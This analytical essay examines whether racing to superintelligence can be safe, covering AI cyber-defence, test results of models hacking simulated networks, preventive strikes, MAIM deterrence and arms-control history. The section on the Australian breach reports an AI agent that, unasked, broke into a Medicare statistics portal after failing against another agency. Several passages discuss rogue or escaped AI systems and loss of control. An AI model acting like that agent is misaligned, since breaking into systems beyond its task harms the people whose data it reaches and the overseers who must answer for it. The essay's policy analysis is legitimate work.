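Karnofsky's "deployment problem" is the question of what to do with powerful AI once somebody can build it safely. He compares developers to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine can kill them all. He hopes that careful developers and governments will together always have enough power to contain careless ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Careful developers should therefore hold back a system while it might be dangerous, but deploy it quickly once they are confident that it is safe, so that it can help protect everyone else.

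A safe AI could find security holes before attackers do, watch for signs of dangerous projects, and make it harder for a rogue AI to earn money or win allies. Amodei also expects well-built AI to be among the best defenses against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. But he denies that his "Race to the Top" is an attempt to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one.

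The United States would start with advantages. An escaped system has only the computers it can steal or rent, while American defenders could use most of the world's best data centers. A lead in AI also gives early warning. If American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, defenders can use them to learn what attackers will be able to do and spend those eight months repairing software. These repairs accumulate, so attackers have to keep finding new holes.

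Bostrom recommends this order of development as a general principle, which he calls differential technological development. He argues that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that, ideally, the protection arrives first. In safe racing, the leader therefore needs its lead to build defenses as well as to align its AI and keep a decisive advantage. Some of this work can run in parallel because different people patch hospital computers and study alignment, though both groups may need the same chips.

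Biological defense is slower. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorize it until that December. AI could shorten the design stage, but trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time, and better AI speeds those up less. Air filters, protective masks and early detection are more promising because they work against many germs, including new ones. A government can buy them without superintelligence, but it has to do so in advance.

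In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if people remained reckless, though he stressed that they were taking far more risk than they should. His estimate doesn't separate good luck with alignment from good defenses, so it is little help in estimating *d*. Even odds would also be poor for a plan meant to provide protection.

### Why defense might not be enough

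Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more doubtful about containment. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), he argues that destroying things is easier than protecting them, and that careful people would hold their own AI back. They would want to supervise it, keep it within the law and stop it from interfering with other people's property, and they might not trust it with the powers a good defense required. An out-of-control system would have no such limits and could use weapons, such as pandemics, that kill people without damaging computers.

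Governments relax their rules in an emergency, so the legal limits might not last long after a first attack. They also matter less for defenses that a country can build on its own territory with its citizens' consent, such as better software and cleaner air. Byrnes's argument is strongest when defense means entering someone else's network to remove a rogue system.

According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, offense has often won because defenders have to secure many weak points, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company depends on 100 programs, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable hole. The chance that at least one does is 63 percent. To get that below 5 percent, each program would have to be about 20 times less likely to contain one. The same essay argues that if AI could decisively favor defenders in the most important areas, the world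 might have less need for global measures that are hard to coordinate, such as a pause. Such an advantage for defenders is probably the best hope for safe racing that never needs an agreement.

Bostrom asks what would happen if some technology permanently favored attackers. He imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people among billions would, and they would destroy cities. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless states gain far more power to police individuals and to solve problems between themselves. He leaves open whether this is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

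He says that in the case of the homemade bomb, greater caution by one party "would do basically nothing." If a technology has a hidden danger, caution by its first developer can help, but only if careless developers don't get it soon afterward or somebody makes the world safer before they do. A leader that aligned its superintelligence would be in this second position. Its caution would delay the danger, and the outcome would depend on what it did before others caught up.

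The economist Robin Hanson criticizes this way of thinking in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has not seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely but extreme cases, since lawyers have found that extreme cases lead to bad laws. These are reasonable objections to preparing for every imaginable invention, but they are weaker against preparing for an ability that testers can already measure. For hacking, testers now have something close to the data series he asked for.

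### Hacking and hardening in 2026

The security company Irregular tests whether AI can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The growth is large, but these are test results rather than counts of victims, so they don't fully answer Hanson.

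Britain's AI Security Institute built a harder test of a complete attack, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose designers left no deliberate way in and reviewed its security (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, attacking a thousand networks would cost about $50,000, so an attacker would not need a large data center.

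The conditions favored the attacker, though. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore shows what AI can do to an undefended network, but it is almost no evidence about a contest between two AI systems. Many real organizations are closer to the undefended case, however. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

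An American model reached this level first, so defenders have some time. If Chinese models are about eight months behind, one of them could match the result by about August 2027. If the best open-weight models are only four months behind, anyone might be able to download such a model by April 2027 and remove any safeguards. Catching up may take longer, since Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than its general test scores suggested. Still, hospitals and power companies often need more than a few months to replace old software.

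The most encouraging evidence for defenders comes from Anthropic and its partner Theorem. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude model wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first. Human experts once needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4.

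A proof is better than a patch because it holds however clever the attacker is. If no input up to a certain size can crash a program with a memory error, a superintelligence can't find one that does. But each proof covers only the properties that somebody chose to verify, under stated conditions. It doesn't stop an attacker from stealing a password or bribing an employee. And 123 libraries are a small start, since there are millions of open-source packages and most companies also use private software.

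Both sides can find support in these results. Over several years, proofs and automatic repairs could make AI hacking much less dangerous than it is now, but in the next year or two, attackers may improve faster than organizations can install the repairs. A race makes that early period more important because it shortens the time before rivals have dangerous systems.

Defense also depends on other governments. The United States can harden its own power grid, but it can't make India or Brazil harden theirs, and a rogue system could operate from computers in those countries. American AI that searched foreign networks for intruders could also spy on the networks' owners, so China would almost certainly refuse it, and some allies might too. Any protection beyond American borders would therefore need the international consent that safe racing was supposed to make unnecessary.

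### The breach in Australia

In June 2026 an American AI system harmed Australia, a US ally. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events using documents that a minister released to the Australian parliament. On June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

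The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted data or kept access to the server. But nobody had told the agent to attack anything, and it had moved on to a second target when the first one resisted.

The delays matter most for containment. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On September 10 it emailed a public tips inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on September 19, exactly three months after it happened.

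*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response to the hack. The company apologized and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (The Queenslander, 2026).

In this case the parties were on friendly terms, and the company eventually reported itself. A Chinese lab in the same position might not notice the break-in either, and if it did, it would have more reason to stay silent. A spreading rogue system could do a great deal in three months. Better monitoring would shorten the delay, but a leading state can install it only in its own labs and networks.

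For countries that don't build frontier AI, such as Australia, American labs contribute to *b*, the chance of a grave failure abroad. These countries have no *a* to reduce, and an American victory in the race would not by itself make them safe. They therefore have a reason to want rules that bind the leader as well as its rivals.

### Stopping a rival's project by force

A state that can't contain a dangerous foreign system might try to prevent anyone from building it. Karnofsky's list of possible measures for stopping reckless projects includes sanctions, cyberattacks and, at the extreme, military strikes. This reduces *b* in the formula by force instead of by agreement.

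Export controls are the mildest way to slow a rival's AI project and are already in use. They destroy nothing, but they give the rival a reason to build its own chips. Sabotage goes further. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. It also spread beyond the plant, and by September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 percent of them outside Iran. The worm did little harm elsewhere because its makers had written it to attack one kind of equipment. An AI agent built for sabotage would be more adaptable, and so more dangerous if it escaped.

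Bombing can also drive a project into hiding. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and more determined nuclear weapons program. A government that lost a large data center could spread its remaining chips over many small sites that would be harder for outsiders to watch. A strike might also kill the staff who were keeping a dangerous system under control.

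An attack on a foreign AI project is less likely to make anyone safer if the leader has good defenses. Let *p* be the chance that the project causes a disaster that the leader can't contain, *s* the chance that an attack stops the project, and *w* the chance that the attack starts an equally terrible war. Ignoring the small chance of both disasters, the attack reduces the danger only if *w* < *sp*. Suppose the project has a 30 percent chance of failing dangerously and an attack has an even chance of stopping it. If the leader can't contain any such failures, the risk of war must be below 15 percent for an attack to reduce the danger. If the leader can contain 80 percent of them, the limit drops to 3 percent.

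The leader would have to estimate these numbers from intelligence reports about a system it had never tested. It might destroy a safe project, or believe what it wanted to believe about a competitor. Beijing could make the same calculation about American data centers.

To police the world, the leader would also need extraordinary surveillance. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones and AI analyzes the recordings. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. But he notes that perfect control within each country would not stop the governments themselves from taking dangerous risks. If one country ran the system for everyone, the others would have to trust it with nearly unlimited power.

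The threat of force is least credible against a nuclear-armed state. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The United States could perhaps shut down a reckless company in a small country, or press that country's government to do so. But it has more reason to fear unsafe AI from China than from any other rival, and China is also one of the most dangerous countries to attack.

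## Would rivals let one state win?

American AI does not have to malfunction to threaten China. An aligned system does what its owner wants, and its owner may want to weaken or overthrow a rival government. Let *a* be the chance that the United States aligns its superintelligence, and *h* the chance that it would then use the system to dominate China. If a misaligned superintelligence would also be a disaster for China, the total danger as seen from Beijing is

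(1 − *a*) + *ah*.

If Beijing puts *h* at 50 percent, raising *a* from 50 to 90 percent lowers the danger from 75 to 55 percent. Perfect alignment would lower it only to 50 percent. American safety work therefore reduces the danger to China, but it can't remove the part that comes from American intentions.

Washington could promise to use its AI only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that any rival would believe this, and give Russia as an example. Some advocates of racing have made such a promise harder to believe. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry. Chinese leaders associate 1991 with the Soviet Communist Party's loss of power and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

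### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer, since war destroys things they both value. One reason is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer fair terms today, but nobody can make it keep them once it can demand more. The declining state may therefore fight while it still has a chance, even if neither side is misinformed about the other.

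Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces the danger to large, rapid shifts in power. A simplified example shows why size matters. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, with a tenth of that value coming before the shift and nine-tenths after it. If the follower fights now, it can expect *p* − *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is the cost of war. If it waits, the leader can give it at most everything available before the shift. Afterwards the leader will offer only what the follower could still gain by fighting, which is *p*′ − *c*, or nothing if that is negative. The follower attacks now if

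*p* − *c* > 0.1 + 0.9 × max(0, *p*′ − *c*).

With *p* at 0.4 and *c* at 0.1, fighting now is worth 0.3 to the follower. If the shift lowers the follower's chance of winning only to 0.35, waiting can be worth up to 0.325, so the leader can offer enough to prevent a fight. If the shift lowers that chance to zero, waiting is worth at most 0.1, and nothing the leader can offer today is enough. Aschenbrenner hopes good terms will persuade the losing side not to attack, but terms that take effect only after the victory have this problem.

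If the cost of war, *c*, is above 0.3, even a state about to lose everything does better by waiting. A nuclear war would surely put *c* above that level, so a state is most tempted to attack when it expects to suffer little harm as a result, as it might with sabotage or a cyberattack. States have also let large shifts in power happen. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s and decided against it, although a Chinese bomb did not threaten the United States with permanent defeat.

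Fearon himself doubts that AGI would cause a shift this large. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea has 7 percent of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A nuclear state that feared AGI could disconnect its weapons controls from outside networks, build decoys, or choose between plans at random so that no computer could predict its choice. It could even hide small nuclear devices in the enemy's country in advance.

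If Fearon is right, China has little reason to attack, but the United States also has much less to gain by winning. Advocates of racing are inconsistent if they tell Americans that the lead will be decisive but assume that China will see it as harmless.

Leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than the facts. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that stability depends on decision-makers' expectations about AGI. A government could attack a rival to prevent a disarming strike, even if AI would never have made such a strike possible.

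### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman base their argument against racing on two assumptions: superintelligence would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first, and governments understand this and care above all about survival. Advocates of racing need the first assumption because otherwise no prize would justify the danger, and the second because otherwise China would have no reason to race and the United States would have no rival to beat. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, but they don't argue that either assumption is true.

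The danger of war comes from the commitment problem. A nuclear state that expected to lose its deterrent permanently might attack American data centers and chip factories before the project was finished. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to avoid all-out retaliation by the United States. Most of these attacks would not break China's official promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Leaders have taken great nuclear risks over smaller stakes. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even.

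Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a significant risk of such a war:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States keeps its progress secret. They think this is unlikely, because China could watch data centers, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
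- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning. But then the race is very close, and the leader has no safety margin.

A follower that hopes to catch up has a reason not to attack, which creates a serious problem for safe racing. A large lead gives the leader time for alignment, but it also removes that hope. Better protection against theft has the same drawback, since a rival that can't steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.

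This list leaves out the possibility that China judges an attack too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited strike might seem less risky than permanent defeat, which is plausible but hard to test. The countries could also move gradually toward superintelligence through ordinary commercial AI, with no single project for a rival to attack. In April 2025, *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said that nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

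If AI can give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control is also both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every foreign military could probably defeat its owner's too. To be decisive, it would also have to outperform every other advanced AI system of its time, which suggests very rapid improvement. Methods that controlled a weaker system might then fail, with little time to develop new ones. Safe racing therefore needs AI to improve fast enough for a lead of months to be decisive, but slowly enough for alignment to keep up. A leader could try to stop just before the fastest stretch, as Greenblatt proposes, but it would have to recognize in time that this stretch was about to begin.

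If the United States avoided both dangers, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the army as over China.

### When racing looks safer

Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational government might race anyway. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one and that this will end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will race, because racing carries the lower risk.

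For humanity, extinction is much worse than domination by one state. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life. Katzke and Futerman need an argument that works for selfish states, because they don't expect governments to think like Compton.

The example leaves out the risk of a preventive attack. If racing also carried a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war, and the two risks were independent, the total danger from racing would rise from 10 percent to 23.5 percent (1 − 0.9 × 0.85). Holding back, at 20 percent, would then be safer. It would also be safer if an agreement cut the chance of a disastrous Chinese project from 20 percent to 5 percent. The right choice for the United States therefore depends on what it expects China to do.

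### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a simple game. Each side chooses to race or to hold back, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| United States races | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

In this game, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If it expects the rival to race, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable here, and which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other to hold back.

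Let *x* be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 10*x* on average, and racing is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*. Restraint is therefore better if 10*x* > 1 + *x*, or *x* > 1/9. A government that was only 12 percent sure of its rival's restraint should hold back too. Katzke and Futerman give no figure for this threshold, but they note that it falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

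The threshold rises if winning alone is worth more. If it is worth *T* instead of 2, restraint is the better choice when *x* > 1/(11 − *T*).

| Value of racing alone (*T*) | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | Restraint never pays more than racing |

The threshold also rises if losing is worse. In the original game, a state that holds back while its rival races scores 0, only one point less than if both had raced. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be a catastrophe might change that 0 to −10, which would raise the threshold to 58 percent. Katzke and Futerman could answer that a race would probably end in catastrophe too, so the two scores should stay close. The game can't settle this disagreement, because it takes as given how bad a race is compared with defeat.

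Another objection is that leaders, not countries, decide whether to race. A president or party chief who won the race would gain power and a place in history, while ordinary citizens would bear most of the danger. If winning alone is worth 2 to the citizens but 12 to their leader, the leader will race even when sure that the other side won't. Commercial profits could push a government the same way. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for the decision-makers, and more trust won't help. But leaders can also die in a nuclear war or lose everything to an AI they can't control, so their interests should move closer to their citizens' as the danger becomes obvious.

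One RAND report models the race by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up. The result could be a prisoner's dilemma, according to RAND's newsletter. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) adds growing shared risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Convincing governments that the shared danger is real may therefore encourage restraint as much as building trust between them.

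### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes to keep the peace by making threats of sabotage explicit. It is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The idea is that each country knows its rival will disable any project that could produce a decisive advantage, so neither starts one.

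Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* breaks the reasoning into steps. The United States and China both believe that superintelligence would bring world domination. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China. The two therefore settle for slower progress and a balance of power.

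A state that saw a threatening project would start small, such as by secretly spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. States have sabotaged weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear program and more recent cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's.

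MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on revenge after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that MAIM can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. They also think today's AI projects are easy targets, because the data centers are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most labs have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. To keep the arrangement stable, states would explain in advance what they would attack and why, allow some inspection, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panicked.

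Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe in *Against racing to AGI* that this would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. If this worked, it would end safe racing. The United States could keep its lead in ordinary AI, but China could block the final step.

### Could either side see the line being crossed?

Deterrence needs a line that the other side can recognize. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing it at "intelligence recursion," in which a huge number of AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI objects that this would leave very little time to respond, because the next step could be superintelligence. A country could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it after its main training.

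Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence, and that states could agree on earlier lines if necessary. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive an attack would have to be.

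The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, but automated research looks much like ordinary work at an AI company. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A Chinese spy agency would have to make the same judgment with less access and much more at stake.

A project might also be hard to find. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a government could build data centers underground, spread training over many sites, or put chips in a steel mill that already uses a lot of electricity. Large data centers are currently hard to hide, but satellite images like those of Horinger can't show whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to automate research.

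According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with spying and vague warnings and add formal verification later. That is possible, but the first years would then be the most dangerous, because each side would have to act when its information was least reliable.

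### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers who discover that a training run has been sabotaged can go back to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, a famous success, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's projects, and both have continued more slowly.

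A delay may not be enough of a threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Let *G* be what a state would gain from success, *C* what it would lose if a rival stopped it, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. The threat deters only if *sC* > (1 − *s*)*G*, or

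*s* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If a state would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, sabotage must work more than 90 percent of the time to deter it. If it would gain 99 times as much, sabotage must work more than 99 percent of the time. A government that believed permanent world domination was possible could easily value it that highly.

The other way to deter is to raise *C* by threatening targets beyond the AI project, such as power plants or military bases. MIRI warns that this turns a threat to block a project into a threat to punish a country, which is more likely to lead to war.

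Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and time on defenses, and it might avoid the riskiest methods because those would attract the strongest response. If it still refused to talk, its rivals would know more about its intentions. These benefits make the race slower and more cautious but don't end it.

### Escalation

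A country that sabotages a rival's project also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that decision by threatening massive retaliation and protecting its data centers. Wildeford and Delaney consider this approach risky, but not obviously riskier than accepting MAIM without clear rules.

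Hendrycks and Khoja think that many of these complaints are really about the race. They argue that governments will have a motive to attack whether or not anyone writes a doctrine, and that without one, governments may attack earlier and with less warning. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the motive would exist without a doctrine, but a doctrine can strengthen it. They want governments to see a bid for superintelligence as a grave escalation, so that disrupting it is easier to justify. A government that accepted this view would also find it easier to justify an attack based on a mistake.

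*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat to them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Safe racing depends on such security, so the measures that protect an American lead could take away China's less violent ways of responding to it.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND studied this question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If so, the United States might have more reason to attack after winning the race than China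 has to attack while losing it. Safe racing could lead directly to such an attack, since a leader that meant to impose rules on other countries would have to stop their projects.

The risk of a preventive attack depends partly on how seriously leaders take AI. According to the AI research newsletter Import AI, policy experts who explain to officials how powerful AI may become could make an attack more tempting, but saying nothing would leave officials unprepared.

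China also has a reason to leave American labs alone. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China may be content to follow closely, let Americans make the discoveries, and then put the technology to better use. An attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. Following closely fits how Chinese labs have behaved so far, but it works only while they can copy American work. The measures the United States took against copying in November 2026 protected its lead but weakened this reason for restraint.

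In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess how close their rivals are. She thinks faster and more open development could make this period shorter and safer. Brundage disagrees, because he sees speed itself as the source of the danger. Even if Kreps is right, speed helps only if development is also open, and racing countries tend to keep secrets.

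Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack, each with a weakness. A country can protect its AI industry, but it would have to guard data centers, power lines, software and people, and an attacker could choose the weakest point. It can threaten retaliation, but such threats are hard to believe when the attack is small or nobody can prove who was behind it. It can also make peace more attractive, for example by letting rivals see what it is doing or sharing some of the technology.

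More recent proposals combine these approaches. In 2026, RAND published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Both differ from MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. An attacker would gain less from a small strike on a resilient industry. But if Chinese leaders still believed that the United States was about to gain permanent control over them, resilience alone could convince them that only a large strike would work. So they would also need reason to believe they could live safely with an American lead.

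## Does a decisive lead make later agreements easier?

Many advocates of safe racing want an agreement with China, but only once the United States has clearly won. They expect China would then have no better option than to agree, and the United States could safely offer generous terms. For this to work, China would have to trust an opponent it could no longer resist, and the talks would have to begin before the worst dangers had passed.

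### What the winner would offer

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China and guarantee not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks Chinese leaders would agree because they would know they could not win. Anthropic made a milder version of the argument in May 2026, when it said a lead was necessary to get favorable terms from authoritarian states.

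*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) describes a more detailed arrangement in which countries get access to AI in exchange for following rules. Members would commit to regulating their own frontier AI, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous systems away from nonmembers. The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the advanced chip supply chain, so they could cut off the chip supply of a country that broke the rules. A central organization would set standards and send inspectors, but each state would enforce the standards through its own laws.

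O'Keefe's club could start work before anyone had won the race, whereas Aschenbrenner's settlement comes at the end of it. O'Keefe leaves open whether China could join. He writes that the arrangement would be seriously weakened if China stayed out and built its own advanced chip industry. He also warns that a badly designed program could let a member collect chips or model weights and then leave.

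### When should the weaker side accept?

A follower that is sure to lose gains little by refusing an offer. Let *p* be the chance that it will catch up if it refuses, and count catching up as worth 1 and failing as worth 0. The leader offers a settlement worth *s*, and the follower thinks there is a chance *t* that the leader will keep its word. The follower should accept if *st* > *p*, or

*s* > *p*/*t*.

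The table uses invented numbers to show how a growing lead affects the smallest acceptable offer.

| Situation | Chance of catching up (*p*) | Trust in the leader (*t*) | Smallest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 50% | 90% | 56% |
| Clear lead | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Decisive lead, some trust | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| Decisive lead, almost no trust | 5% | 4% | No offer is enough |

A longer lead makes an agreement easier to reach only if the follower's chance of winning falls faster than its trust that the leader will keep its promises. That trust probably falls, because a follower that has lost the race can no longer punish a broken promise by racing again, as it could in a close race.

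The leader could afford to pay for an agreement. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might make economies grow by tens of percent a year. At 30 percent, an economy would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, and a tenth of its output would exceed its entire starting output. The leader could also punish a refusal. If it could make resistance worse than submission, China might accept without trusting the United States. But the United States would then be imposing terms on a nuclear power, which requires a decisive advantage that Fearon thinks AI will not provide.

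The promise not to interfere is the weakest part of the offer because of the commitment problem. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that promised rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behavior. A state can also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, he adds, but only if they believe they could really hurt it. O'Keefe's plan fits his advice on rewards fairly well, since members would keep receiving access to AI as long as they followed the rules. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, China would have no way to punish the United States for breaking its word.

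Chinese leaders can also look at how earlier American promises turned out. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Neither government had a treaty guaranteeing its survival, but both cases show how much an American promise can depend on who is president.

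The timing of Aschenbrenner's offer is another problem, because Chinese leaders would accept it only after concluding that they were about to lose, which is also when they would have most reason to attack. An offer made once the United States had pulled irreversibly ahead would come too late to prevent an attack or to help the United States align its first superintelligence, which it would already have built.

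### Seven cases from the history of arms control

Governments have tried to limit weapons under very different balances of power.

| Proposal or agreement | Who was ahead | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States, allowed five tons of large warships for every three of Japan's | The limits held until the mid-1930s |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The United States, with the only atomic bombs | The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb in 1949 |
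| Missile freeze, 1964 | The United States, with several times as many long-range missiles | No agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union, far ahead of almost everyone else | Most countries joined, but four nuclear-armed states are outside it |
| Limits on missiles and missile defenses, 1972 | Neither side by much | Both sides accepted limits |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Neither side by much, after an early Soviet lead | Both sides destroyed their missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
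| Disarmament of Iraq, 1991–2003 | The United States, overwhelmingly | Disputes over inspections, then war |

None of the seven cases shows a leader using a growing lead to get its main rival to accept lasting limits. But seven is too few for statistics, and the governments had many reasons for what they did besides the lead.

### The Baruch Plan

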